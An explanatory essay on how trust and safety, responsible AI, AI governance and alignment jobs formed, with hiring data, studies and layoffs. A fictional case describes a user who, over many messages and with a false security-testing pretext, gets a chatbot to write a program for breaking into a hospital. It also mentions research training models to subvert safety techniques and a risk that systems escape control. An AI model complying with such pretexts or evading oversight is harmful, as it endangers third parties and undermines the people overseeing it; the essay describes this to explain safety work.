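# How AI safety jobs formed and what employers hire for

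## The kinds of safety job and the work each does

People in safety jobs at technology companies try to keep online services and AI systems from harming people. Trust and safety workers prevent, detect and respond to harmful content and behaviour by an online service's users. Responsible AI staff work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and social effects of their own organisation's AI systems. Machine-learning safety engineers do technical work to make AI models behave safely. Two related occupations are AI governance, which covers the policies, roles and controls an organisation uses to oversee its AI, and alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, pursue the goals their developers intend.

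In a fictional case that shows how the work divides, a user tells a chatbot that he tests network security for a living. Across a dozen messages, none of them alarming alone, he gets it to write a working program for breaking into a hospital's computers. Real plaintiffs have brought comparable complaints to court. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for killing her husband. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) covers one accusing OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence.

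The trust and safety analyst usually sees the conversation first, after an automated system flags the account. *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026), a job advert from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists duties that include reviewing flagged accounts, making documented decisions under the company's usage policies and escalating new or severe cases. So the analyst reads the exchange, judges whether the story about security testing is credible, decides whether to suspend the account, and escalates the possible attack on a hospital. The analyst also tells the policy writers about gaps in the rules and the engineers about errors in the detection system.

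That last report goes to a safeguards engineer. Safeguards are the measures around a deployed model that prevent or detect misuse. They failed here because the filter checked each message separately, and the harm was in the sequence. Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) describes a job that closely fits this case. The engineer builds classifiers, which are models that sort text or behaviour into permitted and harmful. The engineer also generates artificial examples to train them on and develops monitoring for harms that spread over several exchanges.

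An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and the evaluations engineer turns the user's trick into one. The engineer writes hundreds of conversations that use the same pretext in different words, runs them on the current model and on its successor before release, and counts how often each model complies. Much of the work goes into the systems that run these tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) for dangerous abilities, advertised for an engineer to maintain a system that runs many thousands of containers, or sealed-off software environments, at once. The advert required eight years' experience with cloud infrastructure and listed familiarity with AI safety only among the "nice to haves".

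The alignment researcher asks why a model complied when its developer had trained it to refuse, which none of this explains. The question matters beyond the hospital because a weakness that lets a stranger extract one program today might let a more capable system escape its developers' control later. The researcher would probably never open this user's file and would design an experiment instead. In one project described in Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, staff train language models to subvert the company's own safety techniques, then measure how well the models succeed.

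The responsible AI lead thinks about everyone else who uses the product. A stricter filter will also turn away students and honest security testers, and it may turn away people who write in unpolished English more often than others. The lead has someone measure this before the change ships, and agrees with the product managers on what to tell users about the chatbot's limits. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (Rismani and Moon, 2023) draws on 79 job postings and interviews with 14 practitioners. Some of the managers it describes bring responsible AI practices into product development, as this lead does, while others launch programmes to build the whole organisation's ability to handle such issues.

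Finally, the governance or compliance officer works out what obligations the company has to outsiders because of the incident. A law, a standard or the company's own published commitment may require it to report the incident to a particular body by a particular date. The officer opens a record, attaches the analyst's decision and the new test results, names the person who must approve the repair, and keeps the file for an auditor. Compliance tooling is the software and procedures used to record, test and document AI systems so that an organisation can show it meets its obligations. A hospital or bank that merely buys the chatbot may also employ such an officer.

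### What tells the kinds apart

The most reliable way to tell these jobs apart is by what each worker is worried about. That worry also tends to determine who employs them, what background they have and what they produce.

| Kind of work | Object of concern | Usual employer | Typical background | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | What users do to each other and to the service | Online platforms, marketplaces, AI companies, outsourcing firms | Very mixed: operations, investigations, law, social science | Enforcement decisions, content policies, abuse investigations |
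| Responsible AI | Effects of an organisation's AI on the people it touches | Large technology companies, consultancies | Computer science, social science, philosophy, law | Impact assessments, fairness tests, internal programmes |
| AI governance | Whether the organisation controls its AI and can prove it | Any organisation that builds or buys AI | Privacy, cybersecurity, risk, compliance | Policies, records, audit evidence |
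| Safety engineering: safeguards | Misuse of a deployed model | Frontier AI companies | Machine-learning or software engineering | Classifiers, monitoring systems |
| Safety engineering: evaluations | What a model can do or tends to do | Frontier AI companies, government institutes, non-profits | Software, data or machine-learning engineering | Tests, results, test infrastructure |
| Alignment research | Whether a model pursues the intended goals | Frontier AI companies, non-profits, universities | Machine-learning research, research engineering | Papers, experiments, training methods |

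Trust and safety includes many jobs besides content moderation. The Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the occupation's membership body, counts more than 100,000 people working in the field worldwide. Its *Introduction to Trust & Safety* defines the phrase as an umbrella term for the teams that protect users from harmful and unwanted experiences. Its *Key Functions and Roles* lists the operations staff who moderate content alongside policy writers, data scientists, engineers, lawyers, people who answer police requests and investigators who trace networks of abusers. Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, hold that most trust and safety professionals are not content moderators. They point out that the occupation requires no formal education, training or licence, and their interviewees had studied subjects ranging from social work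 to computer science.

Responsible AI jobs are just as varied. Rismani and Moon sort them into seven occupations: technical researcher; researcher in law, philosophy or social science; data scientist; engineer; policy analyst; manager; and director. They add that often only large technology companies can afford such staff, while smaller ones rely on free materials or bring in consultants and auditors. According to the *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025) from IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, larger companies can divide AI governance tasks among several roles, while smaller ones look for one person who understands AI, has worked in risk and compliance, and can turn legislation into usable policy. IAPP's *The time to professionalize AI governance is now* lists privacy, cybersecurity, data governance, risk management, compliance and organisational ethics as the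 neighbouring professions from which employers can retrain people.

Technical safety jobs also exist in government. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, advertised for a *Research Engineer* to design and run model evaluations and experiments in which people talk with AI systems. Applicants need solid Python skills, experience in data engineering, machine-learning engineering or web development, and enough knowledge of machine learning to follow recent papers.

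### Where the borders blur

A single job title can cover work from more than one category in the table. Anthropic has two kinds of Safeguards Enforcement Analyst. The cyber analyst reviews accounts, which is trust and safety work. The *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* runs evaluations before a model's launch, interprets the results and coordinates the writing of new tests, though the company still looks for people with a background in trust and safety or policy enforcement. The alignment advert includes safeguards research and pre-release assessments of models among its topics, so an alignment scientist might spend a year on work that the table places under safety engineering.

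One kind of work can also go by several names. According to GitLab's *Trust and Safety*, the software company gives the people who fight abuse on its site the title "Security Analyst" and asks for a security or anti-abuse background. Trust and safety roles elsewhere sit in legal, product or operations departments, according to TSPA's *Careers in Trust & Safety*, which advises job seekers to read the duties because "job titles are not always that meaningful". AI governance similarly overlaps with privacy work. IAPP's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* argues that much of governance builds on what privacy staff have done for years, and a privacy officer may do it without a change of title.

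A job's title, department and listed duties can change within months. In January 2026 Anthropic listed a "Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards" job in its "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)" department, with an emphasis on enforcing the terms of service. By August the listing was titled "ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards", appeared under "AI Research & Engineering", and included research on automated attacks against models. Anyone sorting jobs by department would have recorded one trust and safety job lost and one research job gained. For counting, it is better to classify jobs by their duties, and some will belong in two categories.

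### How to read job-posting data

Much of the evidence about these occupations comes from job advertisements, because employers publish them but mostly don't publish staff lists. Researchers collect the adverts from company pages or job boards, often with an automated program, and count them or code their contents. These data show employers' hiring intentions. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and cautioned that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. They add that a single "Research Engineer" listing might lead to one hire, ten or none.

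METR's job feed shows how far a count of listings can differ from the number of open jobs. Since January 2023 it has carried a "General Expression of Interest", which METR describes as a roster that it looks through on occasion. A program that counts listings will count this as a vacancy every month for years. METR also merged its separate applications for research engineers, machine-learning researchers and research leads into one, *Member of Technical Staff*. A merger like this can reduce the number of adverts while the number of people METR wants stays the same or rises.

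Duplicate advertisements, by contrast, inflate the counts. workforceinnovation.ca's *A note on job posting data* (2025) warns that one job may appear on several sites, and Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, adds that employers repeat advertisements. Careful researchers remove the copies, but they cannot recover jobs that nobody advertised. Some employers recruit only internally or by word of mouth, according to the London Datastore, the city government's data service. It is hard to measure how much hiring this leaves out. The essay *Job postings aren’t jobs* cites an analysis of US government survey data by Steven Davis and colleagues, who found that establishments with no vacancies at the end of one month made more than 40% of all hires in the next. Some of those employers may have advertised and filled a post within the month, so the figure is at best a rough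 sign of unadvertised hiring.

Job-posting data is also biased towards better-paid work, according to *Labour Insight data caveats* from Lightcast, a company that sells such data. Almost all computing jobs are advertised online, while low-paid jobs and those in very small firms often are not. Datasets therefore probably catch most openings for safety engineers but miss many for front-line moderators, particularly at outsourcing firms. Lightcast recommends percentages over absolute numbers for a snapshot in time, but percentages can mislead when comparing years. If a company advertises 10 safety jobs among 100 openings one year and 15 among 300 the next, the safety share halves from 10% to 5% even though the company is looking for more safety staff.

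The choice of search words matters at least as much as any of this. Rismani and Moon searched three job sites every two months from March 2020 to March 2022 for five phrases. Two described leads, in either AI ethics or responsible AI, and one described ethicists who specialise in data or AI. The other two contained the word "researcher", one for AI ethics and one for work on fairness or transparency, which also covered engineers. The searches found so few relevant adverts that Rismani and Moon added others from mailing lists and the careers site 80,000 Hours. They kept 79 of the 94 adverts they gathered. Of those 79, 38 were for researchers of some kind, which may reflect the industry but may equally reflect the word "researcher" in two of the five phrases. Searching job titles for the same phrases would miss every trust and safety analyst and safeguards engineer described above. Searching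 for "safety" alone would find them, but it would also return many unrelated jobs, such as factory inspector.

The contents of adverts need the same caution as the count. According to the London Datastore, some employers write a long wish-list and others list only the essentials, so a skill that appears in half of all adverts may not be one that half of employers require. Rismani and Moon held interviews because postings might not match the jobs. Where adverts for managers named a degree, it was mainly a technical one such as computer science, but most of the five managers they interviewed had finished their studies in fields like philosophy, media studies or policy, and had taught themselves the rest.

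## How trust and safety became an occupation

People moderated online spaces for years before companies hired them to do it. Tech Policy Press' *Learning from the Past to Shape the Future* recounts how researchers and hobbyists worked out rules of conduct among themselves on the bulletin boards and mailing lists of the early internet. Website owners later moderated their own sites, deleting comments and blocking spammers. According to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, almost no technology company had a team for this work before the early 2000s.

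The term "trust and safety" probably came from online commerce. Jeff Allen is a former Facebook data scientist who is now chief research officer at the Integrity Institute, a membership body for people in the field. He dated the phrase to about 2000 and said he thought eBay had coined it, in an interview with Jackson (2025) published in *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*. The phrase suits an auction site, where buyers had to trust strangers to ship what they had sold and the company had to keep illegal goods off the listings. Allen was speaking from memory, though, and *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) treats the term's exact origin as unknown.

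### How the tasks became jobs

Each new way of making money online brought its own kind of abuse. Email attracted spam and phishing, search engines attracted sites that gamed the rankings, and online advertising attracted click fraud. Someone at each company had to deal with the abuse, often a lawyer. Section 230, a US law of 1996, shielded online services from liability for what their users posted and left them free to moderate it. A European directive of 2000 protected services that hosted illegal content only if they removed it quickly once they knew of it, so a company that wanted the protection needed staff to read complaints and act on them. TSPA's history traces many early teams to laws like these, which is why trust and safety is still closely tied to the legal department in some companies.

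Platforms also employed ad compliance teams early on, because many countries restrict what companies may advertise. One task was to keep gun sales out of adverts shown in Britain. Allen counts this work as trust and safety under another name. Customer support was another route into the occupation. More than a third of the 47 practitioners Shulruff and Menking interviewed had at some point worked in customer service or content moderation.

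Social media companies turned these scattered duties into departments. In early 2009, Del Harvey was one of two people handling spam and abuse at Twitter. The company worried mainly about spam, impersonation and copyright, but Harvey was seeing a lot of harassment. She wrote to Danielle Citron, a law professor who had published on cyberstalking, and asked for help explaining the problem to her bosses. Citron told Jackson that Harvey had no name for the job and could only list the problems it covered. Citron helped Harvey, and then staff at Facebook and elsewhere, define terms such as stalking and hate speech.

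Two people with a few definitions can run a small service, but not a large one. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees, whom they call Josh, said that when Islamic State execution videos flooded in around 2014 and 2015, his team took them down one by one and users put them up again. Eventually the team asked the engineers for a tool that would find every copy of a known video so that staff could remove them together. Growth also changed the written rules, which had to be broad enough to cover many cases and precise enough for a large workforce, or a program, to apply. As companies grew, they divided one generalist's work among policy writers, moderators, investigators, engineers and people who knew a particular region or language. By the mid-2010s, the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this work, according to *The Evolution of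 Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026).

Companies tended to fund these jobs after a scandal. Citron points to 2014, when abuse campaigns against women in gaming and the publication of celebrities' private photographs made the news, and advertisers objected to appearing beside rape threats. Allen's account from inside Facebook is similar, but he adds that a few employees had usually been warning about the problem for a year before bad press made the company listen. After a Russian influence operation used Facebook's Pages product to reach more than 100 million Americans, the company told every product team to set up its own "integrity" team, and Allen joined one around the start of 2018. Jobs created in response to a scandal are vulnerable when attention moves on. In early 2021 Facebook reorganised its civic integrity team and, by Allen's estimate, told about half its members that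 there were no more integrity jobs for them.

### An association and a shared vocabulary

By then the people doing this work had begun to organise across companies. In spring 2017 Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, read a draft of the bill that became FOSTA, a US law on online sex trafficking, and concluded that its drafters did not understand how internet companies moderated content. Goldman recounts in *A Pre-History of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA)* that he wanted companies to explain their moderation operations on the record, with figures. Organising a conference for this purpose took ten months and more than a hundred phone calls, and in February 2018 a dozen companies presented to an audience of over 200.

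Goldman was struck by how much people at the conference enjoyed meeting each other. An existing professional association saw a market and hired him to analyse it, but in mid-2018 its board decided not to act immediately. Goldman went ahead with Clara Tsao, who had worked on content moderation in government, and Adelin Cai, who had presented for Pinterest at the conference. Tsao incorporated the Trust and Safety Professional Association in November 2019. The three then spent a long time looking for founding sponsors among internet services before launching it in 2020. So the association came about because practitioners wanted colleagues and companies were willing to pay, and no regulator or university gave it any say over who could do the work.

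Other parts of a profession followed quickly. *Content Moderation Futures* dates the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* to 2021 and the association's conference, TrustCon, to 2022. Volunteers wrote a curriculum, glossaries appeared, and universities funded related courses. In 2025 the Safe Framework Specification from the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry group, became an international standard. Shulruff and Menking cite the standard as a sign that "trust and safety" is winning out over rival names such as "integrity work".

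Citron and Waldman still think the occupation is arguably not yet a profession because it has no entry requirements, although the association, the glossaries and the courses have blurred the line. They put the association's membership at over 2,000, roughly 2% of the field's 100,000 or more workers, and moderators can work without joining.

### What adverts asked for and what practitioners found

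In 2021 Toby Shulruff, who had worked for many years on technology and gender-based violence, noticed that the association's website seemed to carry more job postings and that technology companies were recruiting her civil society colleagues as experts on gender-based violence, hate crimes and human rights. Between autumn 2021 and spring 2022, as a master's student at Arizona State University, she collected 112 postings and interviewed six practitioners. In *Trust and Safety Work*, Shulruff (2024) sorts the work into six functions and calls it "a type of internal governance", meaning that company staff were restraining harms that the law had been slow to address. By her account, the work began in content moderation and had expanded by the time of her study to advice on product design, including for physical products such as smart home devices.

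She eventually collected just over 300 postings and 15 interviews. Her project website, *Trust & Safety*, describes how the two sets of evidence differ. Employers advertised for people with "passion" who were also tactful, calm, fair and approachable, and who knew a good deal about the worst of human behaviour. The people she interviewed found that corporate culture placed little value on emotion or caution about risk. Shulruff argues that this mismatch leaves staff worse off than the disturbing material alone would. The interviews show that some practitioners feel this way, but 15 are too few to estimate how many do. Her postings also left out low-paid moderators at outsourcing firms, for whom the material itself may well be the larger burden.

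Shulruff and Menking conducted 47 interviews with trust and safety workers between June 2023 and July 2024. Early entrants had mostly entered the field by accident, while more recent ones had sought it out, as one would expect once the work had become a recognised job. Of the 27 who mentioned their studies, eight had taken political science, six social work or psychology, five computer science and four law. Interviewees most stressed the skill of "seeing both sides", which one compared to a journalist's ability to hold conflicting accounts in mind. It involves questioning one's own biases and balancing empathy with scepticism, and they also use it when explaining users' problems to engineers, lawyers and sales staff. One manager said he looks for diplomatic skill when he hires.

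Most of the interviewees also said that they did the job to protect people. Graham Denyer Willis concluded from 64 interviews in an earlier study that trust and safety staff mainly protect their companies, and Shulruff and Menking acknowledge the disagreement. Their sample leans towards committed insiders. They recruited at industry events and through personal introductions, nearly three quarters of the interviewees had at least ten years' experience, and all but two still worked in the technology sector. People who had lost their jobs and left, or had stopped believing in the work, were unlikely to be included. The two motives are also usually hard to tell apart, since removing a fraudster helps both the users and the company, until protecting users starts to look expensive.

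### The layoffs

TSPA's *The Future of Trust & Safety* describes roles in the field as "rapidly growing and changing" and companies as investing more in them. That growth stopped in late 2022. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October, and in the first round of layoffs, on 4 November, the company cut 15% of its trust and safety organisation, against about 50% of staff overall, according to Yoel Roth, then the head of trust and safety. Roth resigned within days, and Twitter then dismissed contractors. The 15% figure did not include these later cuts, and a specialist quoted in Fortune (2022) said that almost all of Twitter's moderation agents were contractors. In January 2023, *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023) reported at least a dozen further cuts. By April, *‘It’s an especially bad time’* (Duffy, 2023) was reporting layoffs that also affected ethics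 and safety teams at Twitch, Microsoft and Meta.

It is much harder to say how many trust and safety jobs disappeared. The Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety* counts over 40,000 layoffs at Meta, X and Google, but that total covers employees of every kind. KQED's *With Mass Social Media Layoffs, Researchers Warn of Rise in Hate Speech* reports that Meta would not say how many of its cuts fell on trust and safety, and said instead that it still had over 40,000 people working on safety and security. Meta also reported 40,000 in 2025. That number combines moderation with security, and it could stay level even if contractors replaced experienced policy staff.

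People in trust and safety disagree about whether layoffs hit them harder than their colleagues. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said that layoffs touch every department but that trust and safety "is usually really gutted". Allen, who admits to having little data, thinks the cuts fell fairly evenly except on two groups at Meta, the partnership teams and the researchers who asked users about their bad experiences. If he is right about the researchers, their loss matters more than the size of the group suggests, because a company without them can still respond to reports but will be slower to learn about harms that nobody has reported.

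Those who kept their jobs found them less secure. For *The End of Trust and Safety?* (2025), Rachel Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 professionals from gaming, marketplaces and AI platforms about the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. According to Shulruff and Menking's summary, extreme content, insecure employment and public misunderstanding together damaged people's wellbeing. Interviewees also said that written policies did not fit real cases and that they depended on other teams to get anything done. After Musk released internal company documents, the "Twitter Files", staff received death threats and some had to flee their homes, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Black in Moderation*. Tech Policy Press' *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* says that executives had by then begun to treat the teams as a cost and not an asset. 5Rights Foundation's *New 5Rights report exposes how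 tech companies silence Trust & Safety teams* says that executives frequently overrule safety recommendations.

### Has the work narrowed to compliance?

Casey Newton, a journalist who has covered content moderators since 2019, went to TrustCon in July 2025 hoping to find a leader in the field who would publicly object to companies' retreat from trust and safety, but found none. In Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025), he attributed the retreat partly to pressure from US conservatives and Musk's example. He also blamed the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires platforms to undergo risk audits. In his view, the act hastened the decline of an idealistic effort to promote human rights into "a dull compliance regime". Companies turned their attention to Europe, where they had legal obligations, and relaxed their efforts in the United States.

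Citron and her co-author Ari Waldman explain how this could happen without anyone intending it, drawing on sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on how companies absorbed laws against discrimination. Suppose a law tells platforms to reduce risks to children. A company lawyer turns the law into a memo, a product manager turns the memo into a list of tasks, and an engineer builds what is on the list. Each of them interprets the instruction in terms of their own job, and Waldman compares the process to a game of telephone. The company may end up with complete paperwork and a product that is no safer. Meanwhile, work that policy, design and engineering used to do together has become the job of a single department. Waldman told Jackson that this shift would have been a problem even if no one had been fired.

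Newton's column drew more replies than almost any other he had written, and he published a selection in Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025). Matheus Bevilacqua, who had worked at Uber and Zoom, agreed with him and said that companies now often ask only what minimum will keep them from being fined. An employee of a large platform disagreed, writing that the European act raises the minimum without preventing companies from doing more, whereas the idealism Newton missed "did not work". Chris Roberts, another practitioner, argued that the job can succeed only behind the scenes. Workers at the conference had already told Newton that their daily work was much the same as before. They were building age checks and systems to detect child grooming, because new laws had forced their employers to pay attention. In a survey of Integrity Institute members, 84%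 said they wanted more regulation of social media, although people who join such a body are probably keener on reform than most.

*Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* (Jackson, 2025), a review of Citron and Waldman's article, argues that they blamed the wrong thing. Jackson attributes recent harms, including violent hate speech and nonconsensual nudity, to companies that did not care about the consequences, and notes that Meta loosened its hate speech rules voluntarily. The dates support him at least for Twitter, where Musk made his deepest cuts before the act's main duties applied. The history of the field also makes Citron and Waldman's charge look less novel. If many of the first teams existed to comply with the laws of 1996 to 2000, then the idealistic period whose end Newton regrets was perhaps an exception that lasted eight years.

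Even so, Citron and Waldman may be right about the work that remains. When a company cuts voluntary work and keeps what the law requires, compliance becomes a larger share of the job without anyone doing more of it. Workers would then experience the job as Bevilacqua describes, and this would also be consistent with the reply that the law has raised the minimum that companies must do. Shulruff has offered her job postings to other researchers, and comparing the duties in them with those in current adverts could help to show whether compliance tasks have multiplied or other tasks have vanished.

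### Moves to AI companies

Many of the people who lost their posts stayed near the field. Allen says they are now filling jobs at regulators and civil society organisations, and some have moved to AI companies. Anthropic looks for people with a trust and safety background when it advertises for enforcement analysts. Del Harvey, by then the association's chair, shared a stage with Anthropic's head of safeguards at TrustCon in July 2026, which drew nearly 1,400 people. Harvey argued there that AI safety is the next stage of trust and safety, not a new discipline (Magid, 2026, *TrustCon Explores Trust and Safety in the Age of AI*). This is convincing for the misuse of chatbots, where a company needs usage rules, ways to spot violations and staff to act on accounts, much as Twitter did. It is less convincing for alignment research, because nobody at a social network had to ask whether the software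 was pursuing its own goals.

People move both into and out of AI companies' safety teams. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, came from Google, where he had led the work of building large language models into Google Assistant. His predecessor, Vinay Rao, left for ROOST, a non-profit that develops online safety tools, according to The Information.

AI companies also recruit specialists in particular dangers who may never have worked for a platform. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) describes a policy manager job covering chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, and mentions a similar job at OpenAI. *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, says that Anthropic was hiring 32 safety and security specialists in subjects including cybercrime and financial fraud. Shulruff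 saw platforms doing something similar in 2021, when they were hiring experts on gender-based violence. These sources don't count how many people have moved from platforms to AI companies, and an advert for an explosives expert is weak evidence of such a move.

AI companies contract out some of this work, as Twitter did with moderation. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) describes ThroughLine, a New Zealand firm run by Elliot Taylor, a former youth worker. When a chatbot detects that a user may be at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, ThroughLine matches the person with one of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all hired it. In April 2026 Taylor was talking with The Christchurch Call, an anti-extremism initiative, about extending the service to violent extremism. The initiative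 would advise on a chatbot for people who show signs of extremism, which had no release date. If the project succeeds, AI companies may buy expertise on extremism from outside without creating many jobs of their own.

The political dispute over content moderation has spread to AI safety. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), a hostile account from an advocacy group, calls some AI safety figures "regulatory migrants" from work against disinformation. In a post reproduced as *This is Trust & Safety 2.0* (2026), the investor David Sacks attacked a plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. He compared the evaluators to the platform teams that, in his view, had censored conservatives. Both mainly criticize evaluators and researchers, and the foundation names too few people to show a general migration. But someone who left a platform because of threats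 may hesitate to take an AI job that attracts the same accusations.

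## How responsible AI became an occupation

Trust and safety teams deal with users' behaviour, but in the second half of the 2010s technology companies also came under attack for the behaviour of their own software. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) lists the scandals behind the pressure, including the role of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica in the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum; racial bias in facial recognition and in software that predicts whether defendants will flee before trial; and tools for the battlefield and immigration enforcement. Companies first responded by publishing principles. Google released its own in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage.

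Such principles usually promise fairness, transparency and accountability, but an engineer cannot build anything from those words alone. Suppose a lending model approves 60% of men and 45% of women. It does badly on a test called disparate impact, which compares approval rates between groups, but it might do well on one called equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who would have repaid. Somebody has to choose the test, decide how large a gap the company will accept, pay for the data and persuade a product manager to wait for the answer. Ali, Christin and colleagues found in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) that engineers who learned of these tests wanted a pass mark. They asked one ethics worker whether it was 80% or 85%, and he often had no legal standard to give them.

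At first, people did responsible AI work on top of their own jobs. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners, dating from 2019 to August 2025. In the early studies, developers came across bias "by happenstance" or raised it in "water cooler conversations", and many had never tested for fairness. Deng and colleagues take 2018 as the year most technology companies became active in the area. Once companies had made public promises, enthusiasts' spare time was no longer enough, and some companies began paying people to make sure the promises were kept.

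### The ethics owner

Metcalf and colleagues use "ethics owners" for staff who "owned" ethics in the corporate sense, meaning that they answered for it across the company without necessarily doing all the work. *Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020) describes their task as "translating public pressure into new corporate practices". One ethics owner, at a company that sells software to other businesses, turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guideline for screening out troubling customers. She also reviewed products, ran workshops for ethics owners from other companies and spent a fair amount of her paid time criticising her own industry.

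Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Most had strong backgrounds in computer science, and nearly all gave outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. Unlike lawyers and security staff, ethics owners had inherited few methods or rules for their work. Their place in the company was also unclear, because their work bordered on legal, policy, research, content moderation and product design. Companies had to decide whether an ethics owner should report to a technical executive, such as the chief information officer, or a more outward-facing one, such as the chief legal counsel.

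Many ethics owners also lacked the authority to stop a launch. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of them current or former ethics workers, who described companies in which product managers controlled the money and the timetable. One said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team in "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Academics had publicly criticised another interviewee's part of his company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He was a director who did not work on ethics, and he said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team because the company was well managed and such problems rarely surfaced.

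Performance targets and reorganisations weakened ethics workers further. One intern's team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving its product unrestrained than by restraining it, and he never saw evidence that strong. The team had three bosses during his three months, and he could not find out which projects earlier staff had already tried. Ethics workers therefore relied on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another left his company because, if a problem surfaced close to a launch, he would have had to blow the whistle without protection.

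Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people for these interviews, and many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviews therefore cannot show how many ethics workers were powerless, and they may leave out both those who were content and those with the most serious disputes. But in interviews that Metcalf and colleagues published four years earlier, one person similarly described having to negotiate for the power to approve a project.

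Metcalf and colleagues doubted that more authority would be enough. They argued that companies handle ethics with methods they already trust, such as checklists and software that measures bias, and that completing a checklist can leave everyone thinking that ethics "has been done". Companies also copy each other, but while they can study a rival's public scandals, they rarely hear about the products it decided not to launch. As a result, they get better at avoiding past scandals but share the same blind spots about everyday harms. I expect this is most true of companies that adopt a checklist to quieten critics. A checklist does have one advantage for an ethics owner without authority, because a new manager can still use it after a reorganisation has scattered the people who wrote it.

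### Seven occupations and their skills

Rismani and Moon sorted their 79 adverts from 2020 to 2022, and their 14 interviewees, into seven occupations.

| Occupation | Adverts | Interviews | Main work | Skills and qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | 2 | Research on fairness, explainability, safety, alignment and privacy that serves the company's needs | Programming, research, leadership; usually a PhD in computer science or a related field |
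| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | 3 | Impact assessments; advice on policy; liaison between research, product and legal teams | Qualitative and quantitative methods, basic programming, facilitation; a PhD in just over half the adverts |
| Data scientist | 10 | 0 | Preparing data, building models and testing them for fairness and transparency | R, Python and SQL; model auditing; some knowledge of regulation and sociology |
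| Engineer | 8 | 0 | Tools and workflows that test for bias, explainability, safety and alignment | Software development, machine learning, system safety |
| Manager | 7 | 5 | Bringing responsible AI into products, or launching a company-wide programme | Business judgement, handling competing priorities, winning people over |
| Policy analyst | 4 | 1 | Interpreting policies, applying them inside the company and talking to regulators | Knowledge of law and precedent, familiarity with AI, management |
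| Director | 4 | 2 | Strategy for adopting AI principles across the company | Relationship-building, leadership, technical and policy knowledge |

A few jobs fitted none of the seven, including a data ethicist, a dataset lead and a safety specialist who tested systems built on language models for failures. Including these, the paper's counts add up to 78 adverts and 15 interviews. Each differs from the stated total by one, which is too small a difference to matter.

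Rismani and Moon based their profiles of the data scientist and the engineer only on job adverts, because they interviewed nobody in either job. In the other occupations, employers asked for skills from many disciplines, while the people who held the jobs had usually specialised in one or two and learned to work with colleagues from the others. Many described themselves as translators, since statisticians and lawyers mean different things by "fairness". Employers wanted researchers in law, philosophy and social science to understand research methods, regulation and AI development, and interviewees said that people with this knowledge were "very difficult to recruit".

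Interviewees had often created their own posts or been the first to hold them. Some still had to explain to colleagues why the company should pay for ethics assessments. Job adverts for technical researchers and engineers listed safety and alignment alongside fairness and explainability. Employers had therefore not yet clearly separated responsible AI from the safety engineering that frontier AI companies now hire for. Some interviewees thought responsible AI would eventually become part of everyone's job, while many expected companies to keep needing specialists.

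### Disputes and cuts at four companies

The first widely publicised dispute was at Google. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, left after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and Gebru said it had fired her. In February 2021 the company fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, for what it called breaches of its conduct and security rules. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited the case of Gebru, who is Black, as evidence of the risk people from marginalised backgrounds take in this field. In April 2024 Google moved its responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind, which builds its models, and put other responsibility teams under trust and safety.

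Twitter's ethical AI team had published evidence of bias in the company's own algorithms. Elon Musk dismissed almost all of the team in November 2022, during layoffs that also cut trust and safety staff. The company, now called X, has no known successor to the team.

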